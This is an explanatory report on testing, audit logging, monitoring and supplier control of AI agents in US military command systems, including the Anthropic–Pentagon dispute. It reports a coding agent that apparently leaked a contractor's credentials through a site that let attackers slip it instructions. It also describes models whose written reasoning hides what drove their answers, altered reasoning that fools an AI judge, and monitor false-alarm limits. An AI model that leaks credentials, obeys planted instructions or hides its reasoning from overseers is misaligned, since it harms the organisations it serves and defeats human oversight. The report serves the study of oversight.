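They then compared these assumptions with seven properties of agents. An agent can keep a memory between sessions, adjust its own priorities, gain new tools after approval, devise actions that nobody listed, choose its own sources, and delegate work to other agents. Its behaviour also varies from run to run, and the variation builds up over a long task.

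The researchers found eight assumptions, which they sorted into four groups, and concluded that the properties of agents weaken all eight.

| Group | What testers assume | What an agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | They can sort possible behaviour into classes and test a sample | Devise new actions as it works |
| Specification | They know what inputs the system will receive | Choose its own sources |
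| Specification | The set of connected tools and systems is fixed | Gain tools and helper agents after approval |
| Stability | Repeated trials are independent and come from one stable process | Let early differences carry through to later steps |
| Stability | Results stay valid until somebody declares a change | Change its behaviour through memory, with no new version |
| Stability | The objective stays the same | Reorder its priorities as events unfold |
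| Composition | Tests of the parts are a good guide to the whole | Exchange free text that no specification covers |
| Supervision | An operator understands the system and has time and authority to step in | Work too fast, or change too much, to follow |

The researchers illustrate the specification problem with an agent that recommends where to send units. One recommendation moves a maintenance unit between two support areas. Another removes the unit screening the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. Both reassign a single unit, so a tester might put them in the same class and sample only the harmless one.

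A system's behavior can change after approval even if its software does not. The naval agent passes its earlier observations and conclusions to each new watch without marking which is which. After a month, it might be comparing new contacts with an earlier one whose identification as a fishing vessel was only a guess. Because the software version is the same, the configuration records show no change and nobody repeats the tests. Wiping the memory before each watch would return the system to the state that testers approved, but the crew would lose the continuity they wanted from it.

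An example of a composition problem is a planning agent that assigns supply planning to one helper agent, strike planning to a second and reconnaissance planning to a third. Each returns a plan that is sound on its own, but the supply plan might assume that the force is still in port, while the strike plan assumes that it sailed yesterday. Testing the helpers separately would not reveal the conflict. Staff officers used to catch such conflicts by talking to each other, but the agent has replaced those conversations.

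In the supervision example, the agent that reassigns units issues recommendations as fast as status reports arrive, so the officer's workload depends on the agent's speed. An officer who approves almost everything has in effect handed the decision to the agent. The researchers suggest recording how often operators reject a recommendation, and why.

The researchers base their argument on documents and the known properties of agents. They ran no experiments and found their interviewees through personal contacts. They acknowledge that classified programmes may have solved some of these problems, and that informal practice, including continuous authorisation, may already help with others. They identify supervision as a weakness but do not assess ways to fix it, which would require studies of human operators. Their work is therefore good evidence that published methods cannot support a broad claim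 that a command agent is reliable, but it does not show that any particular agent is unreliable.

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) found that a malicious user could get unsafe output 43 percent of the time by combining two models, each of which complied less than 3 percent of the time when attacked alone. The experiment used civilian models outside any command system, but it shows that a system can be unsafe even when its components are safe individually.

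Richard and colleagues think testers could still support narrower claims. Testers might approve the naval agent for one sea area, one set of sensors and an advisory role. They could grade the steps the agent takes as well as the label it assigns, so that a lucky guess would count as a failure. They could also add a rule outside the model that blocks certain actions, such as deleting a hostile contact, until a person approves them.

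To detect changes caused by an agent's memory, testers could keep a frozen copy of the approved agent and give it a sample of the inputs that the agent in service receives. The difference between their answers would show how far the agent in service had changed, and approval could lapse when the difference passed a limit. Many of these methods come from other industries or from recent preprints, and nobody has publicly validated them for command and control.

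Grading trajectories is labour-intensive, so testers may want to use another AI model as the judge. However, according to Khalifa and colleagues (2026), whom the researchers cite, altering an agent's written reasoning while leaving its actions unchanged can raise a judge's false-positive rate by up to 90 percent.

### How errors add up over fifty steps

Even an agent more accurate than the one in the earlier 20-step calculation will often make a mistake on a longer task. Suppose the naval agent takes 50 steps to update the map and gets each step right 99 percent of the time. If the errors are independent and nothing corrects them, the chance that all 50 steps are right is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60 percent.

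If the agent or a checking program repairs half of the errors before they do any harm, the effective error rate falls to 0.5 percent a step and the chance of completing the whole task correctly rises to about 78 percent. Repairing nine errors in ten raises it to about 95 percent. But errors can be repaired only if there is some sign that a step has gone wrong, such as the error message returned by a failed database query. Mislabeling a ship produces no such message.

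Dependence between errors can move the figure in either direction. If each step is still right 99 percent of the time, the chance of a fully correct task can be anywhere from 50 to 99 percent:

- At the top of the range, all the errors fall in the same runs. One run in a hundred goes wrong at every step, and the other 99 are perfect.
- At the bottom, no run contains more than one error. Fifty steps with a 1 percent error rate then spoil half of all runs.

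An agent's errors probably tend to cluster, because one bad record in its memory can affect everything that follows. For the same number of errors, clustering affects fewer tasks but does more damage to each one. Average accuracy per step does not show whether errors are clustered or spread out. It can also be too high if testers measured it on separate questions with clean inputs.

Testers therefore need to run whole tasks many times. If an agent succeeds in 30 of 50 runs, the margin of error on its 60 percent success rate is about 14 percentage points either way. Reducing that to 5 points takes about 370 runs, and even more if the runs share a memory, because they are then not independent. Richard and colleagues cite a finding by Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026) that the effects developers reported for seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than the normal variation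 between runs.

### The Army's case for continuous scanning

Army leaders argue that they can field software quickly and safely if they scan it continuously. At Fort Irwin in California, the 4th Infantry Division used Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) in a simulated battle. The system had more than 40 applications from over 60 companies, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*. The division's commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, told reporters there that building everything first and then taking it apart for security scans "would take forever".

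Lieutenant General Jeth Rey, who oversees the Army's networks, said security teams scan software as they integrate it and throughout its use. Joe Welch, who leads the modernisation of the Army's command software, said every application also undergoes a risk assessment and a technical review before it joins the system. During recent testing, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in one application and automatically quarantined it while investigators checked for signs of an intrusion.

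The Army has a strong case on security. An attacker can use a known vulnerability until someone fixes it, and a review every few years may leave it unfixed for a long time. The quarantine also shows that the tools can isolate an application without waiting for a person. It is weaker evidence of how well the tools recognise a real attack, because Axios does not report what the investigators found. The Army had reason to improve these checks after the critical memo of 2025.

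Scanning is less useful for judging an AI model. A scanner can verify the supplier's signature, find known vulnerabilities in the ordinary code that runs the model, and detect malicious programs that some model file formats can hide. But the numbers that make up the model contain no readable rule for telling a minelayer from a fishing vessel, and a scan may also miss tampering with the model's training. Once the model is running, monitoring tools can detect an unexpected network connection or an unusual amount of data leaving the system. They can't detect when the naval agent mislabels a ship, because it sends the same kinds of query and writes to the same database as when it gets the label right.

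To find that mistake, testers need cases with known answers. As part of the pipeline, they could run every new version on thousands of such recorded contacts and block any version that did worse than the last. Continuous authorisation would then cover some of the model's judgement as well as its security, though the checks Army officials described to Axios were mainly about security. Tests of new versions would still miss changes from an agent's memory, because those happen between versions.

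### The Pentagon's independent test office

The armed services test their own weapons and software, and they may be reluctant to report that an expensive programme has failed. Congress therefore created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after scandals over the M16 rifle and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. The office oversees the services' operational tests and reports independently to the defense secretary and Congress. Its staff are the Pentagon officials most likely to challenge a service's claim that its command agent works.

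In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's independent test office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and ended all its contractor support. The office had 82 civilians and 12 military staff at the time, a defence official told DefenseScoop (2025). Hegseth said the cuts would save $300 million a year and remove redundant work that affected the delivery of weapons, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025). Former officials said the office's second opinions might get worse but safety might not suffer, according to Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025).

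The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reviewed the results a year later. The staffing table in its report, *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), adds up to 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. Democratic members of Congress cite the same review for a starting figure of 126 (Office of Senator Warren, 2026), so the table may leave some posts out. The office has regained some posts but has only about a third to a half of what it had before.

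Staffing has recovered unevenly. By January 2026, the programme that assesses cybersecurity had 9 of its 10 posts back, while the unit for land and expeditionary warfare had 5 of its former 19. The office may therefore be better able to check whether an Army command system is secure than whether it helps a commander fight.

The office's legal duties remain, but Hegseth told its acting head to drop any work the law did not require (Breaking Defense, 2025). The number of programmes it oversees fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. GAO attributes the decision to several factors, so staff cuts may explain only part of it.

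New command software could also avoid the office's oversight if it is acquired through a faster procurement route. The law does not explicitly place one such route, the "middle tier" for rapid prototyping and fielding, under the office's oversight. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts. According to the letter, GAO recorded concerns that the services might be using fast routes to avoid operational testing.

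The cuts streamlined some processes, but GAO found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. They also lost access to central test data for about two months, because Hegseth had ended the support of the contractor managing it. GAO concluded that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings.

Congress has tried to limit the damage by requiring the Pentagon, in the 2026 defence act, to request enough money for the office to do its job. Lawmakers also ordered a report on how the reorganisation had affected testing, but the office missed the deadline and had still not submitted the report by May 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). By the end of July, according to the Democrats' letter, the office's website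 no longer carried any of its unclassified annual reports, which gave the public its findings on whether major weapons worked.

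## What is recorded while the system runs

Tests before approval can't cover everything a command agent might do, so learning how it behaves in service depends on records. The basic record is the *audit log*, which shows who or what took an action in a system, and when. Armed forces have kept such logs for decades, largely to trace intruders and catch insiders who leak secrets. Engineers designed them to track people, who log in, open some files and log out.

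When the naval agent mislabeled a minelayer as a fishing vessel, an ordinary log might have recorded only that the account MAPAGENT1 changed contact record 4471 at 02:14:07. An investigator could not tell from this entry what the agent had consulted, which version of the model was running, or whether the watch officer had agreed to the label.

### What an agent's log has to hold

To reconstruct the change, the investigator would need at least seven kinds of information.

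| Log entry | In the naval case | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's identity | The map agent aboard this ship, not a copy on another ship | Which software acted |
| Person it acted for | The watch officer who told it to keep the map current | Whose authority it was using |
| Inputs | The radar return, the old fishing-vessel record, the allied reports, its instructions and its memory | What information it had |
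| Model version | The exact model file and its settings | Which other ships run the same model |
| Tool calls | The query to the aircraft, the reply that cloud blocked the view, the search of allied reports | What it tried, and in what order |
| Outputs | The label, and any text the model wrote on the way to it | What it passed on to people |
| Approvals | Who accepted the label, when, and what the screen showed | Whether anyone checked |

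Recording the inputs takes the most care. The log has to keep a copy of what the model received. If it only points to the old fishing-vessel record and somebody has since corrected that record, the investigator will read the corrected version and wonder how the agent went wrong. The log also has to keep a copy of the screen the officer saw when giving approval. An officer who saw only the words "probable fishing vessel" approved the label without seeing that it was based on a match in length alone.

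An agent that can write to its own log can also falsify it, either by mistake or because an intruder controls the agent. Engineers usually guard against this by sending each entry immediately to a separate machine where the agent has no account. They can also add a *hash* to each entry, a short fingerprint computed from the entry's text and the previous entry's fingerprint. If someone later edits an entry, fingerprints recomputed from the log will not match the recorded ones from that entry on. This check cannot detect an action that the system never logged.

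Forward units can also lose the log physically. While the ship's link is down, the log stays on board with the agent, so if the minelayer's mines sink the ship, the evidence of the mistake is lost too. Secrecy also limits who can read the log, because it contains copies of the agent's inputs and is as secret as the most secret of them.

The Army has started asking for such records. Its solicitation for a defensive system called IRON requires a "complete and automated audit trail" for every action the system takes, DefenseScoop reported. Read narrowly, that requirement covers only tool calls and outputs, so the contract would have to add inputs, memory and approvals. Somebody also has to decide how long to keep the records. In 2025 Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, issued guidance on how AI tools should comply with records-management and freedom-of-information rules (Edwards,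 2025, *Army CIO Issues Guidance on AI Compliance With Records Management, FOIA*).

### The Army's memo on the NGC2 prototype

An early version of NGC2, the Army's new command software, did not log what its users did. Gabriele Chiulli, the authorising official for the prototype, reported this in an internal memo dated 5 September 2025, which Breaking Defense first made public. *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*, a Reuters story published by BNN Bloomberg, gives the memo's main findings.

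Any authorised user of the platform could open every application and all the data, regardless of their clearance or whether their job required it. The platform kept no log of user activity, so nobody could trace a user who misused classified information. It also hosted outside companies' applications that the Army had not assessed for security. One had 25 high-severity vulnerabilities in its code, and three others each had over 200 vulnerabilities that still needed assessment.

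Together, these faults meant that an intruder could enter through a flaw in an unassessed application, reach everything from there, and leave no trace in a log. Chiulli wrote that an adversary might gain "persistent undetectable access", and he wanted the Army to treat the system as very high risk. Pomerleau's *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* also quotes his complaint about "a rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight". The memo was about human users, but an AI agent working through a user's account would have had the same access and left no more trace.

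The Army and the companies did not dispute that Chiulli had found problems in the prototype as a whole. Garciga, Chiulli's supervisor, said the memo was part of a process for sorting and fixing vulnerabilities. Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said developers had dealt with the concerns in the normal course of their work. Palantir said that "no vulnerabilities were found in the Palantir platform". That may well be true, but it doesn't address the findings about access and logging across NGC2. According to dev.ua's *US Army finds critical cyber threats in Anduril and Palantir's NGC2*, Army officials also said the fixes allowed the Ivy Sting exercise to go ahead on 15 September without delay.

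Ten days is quick, and finding such faults in a prototype is an authorising official's job. But the Army may not have fixed everything. *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype ‘Very High Risk’*, an unverified Particle.news summary of other outlets' coverage, quotes Garciga as saying that one application still needed work. The Army has not published a second assessment. Even after engineers switch logging on, they cannot recover a record of what users did before.

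The Army has since run cyber defence assessments alongside its NGC2 tests, as Axios reported in August 2026, in addition to continuously scanning new software. It has also changed how soldiers log in. An earlier version of the tablet software made them repeatedly type long passwords while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles, so commanders pushed the companies to let them log in once, with further security controls running in the background. This is better for soldiers, but if a crew shares one tablet, the log may record a whole day's actions under the name of whoever logged in that morning, unless the background controls can distinguish between users.

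### When an agent uses a person's login

The quickest way to connect an agent to a system is to give it somebody's username and password. Suppose the watch officer, Lieutenant Ortiz, gives his to the map agent. When the agent changes record 4471 at 02:14:07, the log attributes the change to Ortiz because it was made through his account. If Ortiz is using the account at the same time, the log mixes his actions with the agent's. The agent can also do everything that Ortiz can, including things unrelated to the map. To cut off the agent, an administrator has to lock out Ortiz as well.

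A better arrangement is to give the agent its own account. When Ortiz assigns it a task, a sign-in service issues a temporary digital pass that names both of them and lists what the task requires. The database checks the pass and allows only what the agent and Ortiz are both permitted to do. The log then shows that the map agent made the change on behalf of Ortiz. If the agent hands part of the work to a helper agent, the helper's pass has to name Ortiz and both agents, or the helper's actions can't be traced back to Ortiz.

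Shared accounts cause a similar problem even without AI. Auditors found that 76,000 network users at US Customs and Border Protection, a civilian agency, could access a single highly privileged service account, a type of account meant for programs (Jamison, 2026, *DHS OIG Finds CBP IT Access Control Deficiencies*). If a log entry gave only that account's name, an investigator would have 76,000 possible users to consider.

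### The coding agent on NIPRNet

The magazine WIRED reported on 29 October 2026 that an AI agent had run for two months on NIPRNet, the Pentagon's unclassified network, under a contractor's credentials. WIRED relied on unnamed sources, and the contractor's employer, the consulting firm Accenture, rejects the allegations.

According to the sources summarised in *Accenture contractor's Claude agent ran on a Pentagon network* (Constantin, 2026), the contractor connected a sensitive system to a personal account for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Several intelligence agencies use the system, which holds controlled unclassified information, meaning sensitive data that officials must review before release. The sources say the contractor gave the agent their own login details so that it could write code and set up cloud servers. This gave it administrative access and let it get around the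 normal login controls. It then wrote code and saved it into the system on the contractor's behalf.

The agent needed internet access for its work. It appears to have sent the contractor's credentials, other passwords and a map of the network to an outside website, which WIRED did not name. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology had flagged that site as high risk because a flaw there could let attackers slip instructions to a coding agent and steal credentials. The agent ran until somebody identified it and closed the gap, according to The Vanguard USA's *Contractor's Claude agent ran on a DOD network, WIRED says* (2026).

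An Accenture spokesperson told WIRED that the allegations "were thoroughly and independently investigated and found to be without merit". The company did not name the investigators. IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* points out that Accenture also did not clarify whether it was denying that the agent had been connected at all. The Pentagon said it does not comment on the status of its networks.

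WIRED's sources also said that Accenture did not at first report the incident to the government. Contractors must report qualifying cyber incidents within 72 hours, but nobody has publicly established that the rule applied here. There is no public evidence that attackers exploited the flaw or that anyone reached the classified networks. TechRadar's *'It’s 100 percent a national security threat'* described the credential leak as confirmed, although WIRED had written only that it appeared to have happened.

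If the sources are right, an ordinary log on that system would have attributed the agent's actions to the contractor. Investigators could have looked for indirect signs, such as commands that arrived faster than anyone can type, or steady traffic to Anthropic's servers. The agent's full trajectory was probably stored on the contractor's computer or with Anthropic, where the Pentagon couldn't access it. The Pentagon has barred its staff from using Claude, but a login screen can't keep out an agent that enters a person's valid password.

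Who wrote the code could matter long after the agent was last used. Developers often test tools on NIPRNet, an unclassified network, before moving them to classified ones. Jake Williams, a former National Security Agency hacker, told WIRED that code could behave normally on the unclassified network and do something malicious on the secret one. A reviewer who wanted to recheck all the agent's code would first have to separate it from two months of the contractor's own work, because both were under the same name.

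### Why a complete log does not explain a choice

If the ship's log had held everything in the table, the investigator could have traced the agent's steps from the radar return through the old record, the clouded view and the allied report to the label. They still would not have known why the model produced "probable fishing vessel" when the same evidence would have supported "unknown".

A model has no readable rule that the investigator could look up to explain the label, as a conventional program would. The ship could in principle store every number the model computed to produce the label, but even the model's developers could not reliably determine from those numbers why the model produced that label.

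Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the log can keep that text. It is worth keeping because it sometimes exposes a plain mistake, such as a length in feet that the model took for metres. But the model produces this text in the same way as it produces the label, and the text may not describe what led to the label. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael, Perez and colleagues (2023) gave models multiple-choice questions after worked examples in which they had reordered the options so that the correct answer was always A. The models then chose A more often on the new questions. Their written explanations justified the answers on other grounds and almost never mentioned the pattern. Newer models may explain themselves better, but an investigator can't assume that the written reasoning describes what led to the label.

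Replaying the event gives better evidence. The investigator loads the same model version, restores the logged inputs and memory, and runs the step many times, because a model may give different outputs for the same input. Then they change one thing and repeat the runs. Say the model outputs "fishing vessel" in 90 runs out of 100 with the old record present, and in 15 out of 100 without it. The old record evidently had a large effect, but the investigator still can't say why, or whether it would have the same effect with another ship in different weather. Replay also requires the exact model version, which the Navy may no longer have if the supplier has withdrawn it.

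### How Army Cyber Command supervises its agents

Army Cyber Command puts people alongside its AI agents as the agents help run and defend the Army's part of the Pentagon's network, so it doesn't rely only on logs read afterwards. Task Force Lexington, a unit of about ten people, develops and trains the agents and builds the software around them, according to AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI*.

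The command assigns each agent a job that a person in the force would hold, such as host analyst, and the agent needs a job-qualification approval before its first mission, according to TechRadar's *The US Army is training AI agents to work alongside human forces*. The agent practises in a sandbox, an isolated environment where its mistakes can't harm the real network, and then moves to the real network with narrow permissions. People check its work and retrain it if necessary before it starts the next task, according to Lawrence (2026) in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*.

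The command loosens these restrictions in stages. *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports that a governance board decides whether an agent may do a given task unsupervised. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, said in August that his staff discussed the guardrails every day and that humans remained responsible for all risk. "We have not turned any agents loose to assume risk on their own behalf," he said (DefenseScoop, *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*). In October he was still asking whether people were ready to let an agent act against a threat.

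This cautious scheme limits the damage a bad agent could do early on, but almost all the public evidence for how well it works comes from the command itself. Eubank said that none of the agents "have strayed to this point", which is reassuring only to the extent that his staff would have noticed if one had. The comparison with a recruit is also imperfect, because retraining an agent produces a new version that may do worse at something it used to do well, whereas a qualified soldier usually stays competent after further training. The log has to show when an agent was retrained, or the board may loosen restrictions based on an earlier version's record.

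A human check also depends on the skill of the person making it. In *A Little-Known Microsoft Program Could Expose the Defense Department to Chinese Hackers*, ProPublica found that Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain Pentagon computer systems, with cleared Americans supervising them. Many of these "digital escorts" lacked the skill to judge the engineers' work. "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell," one of them said. Army Cyber Command's reviewers are presumably better qualified, since they do the same jobs as the agents.

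Reviewers may not have time to check an agent's work. Eubank said an agent could finish in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. Six months is about 125 working days. If checking the result took a tenth as long as producing it by hand, it would take more than 12 working days, and an agent in constant use would need about six reviewers to keep up.

By contrast, for one offensive project the command is seeking an agent that needs minimal human oversight and sends back as little as possible, according to Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026). Sending little would help the agent hide inside an enemy's network, but it would also leave its commanders with little record of what it did.

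### Illustration: checking 2 percent of actions

Once agents work unsupervised, people will probably review only a sample of what they do. Suppose 50 of the agents' many thousands of actions are harmful, and reviewers check 2 percent of all actions at random. Each harmful action has a 98 percent chance of not being reviewed, so the chance that reviewers see none of the 50 is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 percent.

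That figure is consistent with an average of one harmful action per sample, because many samples will contain two or three, and samples with none have to balance them.

The chance of catching a harmful action depends heavily on how many there are. If there are only five, reviewers who check 2 percent of actions would miss them all about 90 percent of the time (0.98⁵). To have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one, they would need to check about 6 percent of actions if 50 are harmful and about 45 percent if five are.

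These figures assume that reviewers recognise every harmful action they look at. If they recognise only half, a 2 percent sample works like a 1 percent sample, and the chance of missing all 50 rises to about 61 percent. Reviewers would easily miss an error in the naval agent's label, since a wrong "probable fishing vessel" looks just like a right one.

The chance of catching harm also depends on whether reviewers sample individual actions or whole trajectories. Reading whole trajectories makes each mistake easier to understand, but if all 50 harmful actions belong to a single trajectory and reviewers pick 2 percent of trajectories to read in full, they will miss the harm 98 percent of the time. A sensible compromise is to review every action of certain dangerous kinds, such as deleting records or changing permissions, and to sample the rest.

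### Illustration: 6,000 false alarms a day

Automated monitoring can examine every action instead of a sample, but people then have to deal with its alarms. Stanley told Congress that the Pentagon had deployed roughly 60,000 agents on its GenAI.mil portal. If each took 100 actions a day, and 0.1 percent of those 6 million actions raised a false alarm, staff would face 6,000 false alarms a day. At five minutes each, these would take 500 hours, or the full working day of more than 60 people.

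The figure of 100 actions is hypothetical, and most of the portal's agents surely take far fewer. A smaller number of agents running continuously could reach the same total.

Real alerts would be hard to find among the false ones. If ten actions a day were harmful and the monitor caught nine, only about one alert in 670 would be real. Staff who had dismissed several hundred false alerts in a row might well dismiss a real one too. Engineers could make the monitor less sensitive, just as they could adjust the threshold for Maven's yellow boxes, but it would then catch fewer harmful actions.

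Published results for military monitoring tools usually leave out the false-alarm rate, which determines this workload for analysts. Panoptic Junction, an AI system that watches Army networks, detected 87 percent of malicious activity as a prototype, according to FedTech's *TechNet Augusta* (2025). In October 2026, Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, put the rate at roughly 90 percent, The Vanguard USA reported. Neither account gives a false-alarm rate, so readers can't tell even roughly how many alerts the system would send analysts each day.

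Some organisations don't read their logs. In June 2026, GAO recommended that two civilian departments and the Small Business Administration fully carry out their monitoring, which includes collecting and reviewing audit logs (Edwards, 2026, *GAO Offers Recommendations to Strengthen Federal Cloud Security Practices*). Army Cyber Command collects such data on a platform called Gabriel Nimbus, which also monitors what users do. Captain Ryan Brown said the command struggled to make sense of so much data quickly enough (Garrett, 2026, *Speed as a Weapon*).

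The command responded by adding two more AI tools, a workflow engine called NimbusAI and a chatbot called GuardianGPT, so that analysts can question the data in ordinary language. Brown said soldiers could now assess threats the software had already identified instead of searching for them. This may be the only practical way to read so many logs, but analysts are unlikely to see an entry that the software doesn't flag. The command could measure how often the software misses harmful actions by planting known examples in the data and counting how many it flags.

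## What the supplier can see and change

An AI company usually learns how its model behaves from the requests that pass through its own servers. On a military network, those requests may never reach the company. Whether they do depends mostly on who runs the computers that hold the model's *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model without asking the company.

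### Three ways to supply a model

If the Navy wants a language model for the agent that maintains a task group's map, the simplest way to get one is to connect to the supplier's own cloud. Each prompt goes to the supplier's data centre, which sends back the answer, so the supplier can inspect prompts (within the limits of its contract), switch to a new version of the model, or refuse the next request. Anthropic's commercial service works this way. Its safeguards detect activity the company considers harmful and can sometimes intervene in real time, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

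In 2025, Anthropic's settings for the general public hindered a legitimate government user. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and the court found no sign that anyone had introduced the limits maliciously.

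The Navy could instead use a government cloud run by a third party, such as Amazon or Microsoft. The supplier gives the cloud company the model's weights, and the company runs the model on computers reserved for government work. The Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version for national security users, through partners' platforms since March 2025. It is undisputed that Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts on these systems, or access, alter or shut down a model once it is in service. Claude Gov has a monitoring tool that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the tool cannot block anything.

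The Navy's last option is to run a copy of the model on an isolated network, such as the ship's own servers. Staff carry the model weights aboard, and the prompts and logs stay on the ship.

| | Supplier's own cloud | Government cloud run by a third party | Copy on an isolated network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the weights | Supplier | Cloud company | Military or integrator |
| Who can see prompts | Supplier and customer | Customer, and possibly the cloud company's administrators | Military, and any integrator staff with access |
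| Who installs updates | Supplier | Cloud company, after it and the customer have tested them | Military or integrator staff |
| Who could cut access at once | Supplier | Cloud company or customer | Whoever administers the servers |

These are typical arrangements, and a contract can change any of them. Some companies both supply the model and operate the cloud. When Google serves Gemini from its own data centres, only contracts and staff permissions can keep the model's developers from reading the customer's prompts. Some government clouds are also isolated networks. Amazon and Microsoft each run data centres for secret and top secret work that are not connected to the internet.

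The integrator may have more power than the supplier in any of these arrangements. Palantir chooses which Maven records reach the language model, and it could also rewrite the instructions that accompany every prompt without changing the model's weights.

Even an isolated copy can stop working because of something its supplier did earlier. For example, the ordinary software that loads the weights might check a licence key and fail to start after a certain date. Engineers can find such a check by reading the code, which is much easier than finding an unwanted behaviour in the weights.

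### The contract terms Anthropic would not drop

The Pentagon's contracts with its partners had always barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits. After 18 months of vetting, the Pentagon gave the company a top secret facility clearance while the limits were in place, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

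The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted a new term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, argues that today's models are too unreliable to select and attack targets with no human involved. It also argues that surveillance law has fallen behind. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

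The Pentagon held that elected leaders and their commanders should decide how to use a lawful weapon or tool, and that no company should have a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, later said Anthropic's leaders had indicated in a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line. If that is accurate, it is easy to see why officers objected to having to call a company during a missile attack. But Michael was describing an offer to relax a ban, and there is no evidence that Anthropic asked to approve operations in general.

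On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the term. If he refused, Hegseth would either designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly two days later. He pointed out that one threat implied that Claude was a danger and the other that it was essential, and he offered to help move the Pentagon to another supplier.

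President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products on 27 February. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Anthropic replied that a designation could legally apply only to work on Pentagon contracts, and the government later conceded that no statute authorised the wider ban.

Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, relying on a four-page memo by Michael. In it, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, leaving the Pentagon with "a black box controlled by a hostile party". The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract: "I think we are very close here." Officials nevertheless ordered Claude's removal from Pentagon systems within 180 days.

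### The two court cases

Hegseth had used two laws, and each sends challenges to a different court. Anthropic therefore sued in both California and Washington on 9 March.

In a filing that month, the government said Anthropic could try to disable or alter its model if it felt someone was crossing its red lines, according to AFP's *Anthropic AI an ‘unacceptable risk’ to military, US govt says* (2026). Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, answered in a sworn declaration that "Anthropic does not maintain any back door or remote 'kill switch,'" as quoted in AI News' *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026). He added that the company's staff could not log in to a Pentagon system to modify a model.

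In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the designation before it. The judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of managing the Pentagon's AI purchases during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

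On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The law in her case defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. She held that the law was aimed at covert acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She also found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising them.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. The law in that case, passed in 2018, is broader and covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function. The majority held that Anthropic does this when it trains restrictions into Claude. The definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", the judges wrote, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting,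 read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage", and concluded that the law covers only deliberate subversion or deception.

The difference between the statutes explains much of the split, and the majority in Washington said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. But the courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. Lin attributed its action to Anthropic's public criticism, while the majority found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term.

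Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that applies to every contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are too few to support a confident forecast.

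The designation under the 2018 law stands. Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply-chain risk and that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

### Could Anthropic have interfered?

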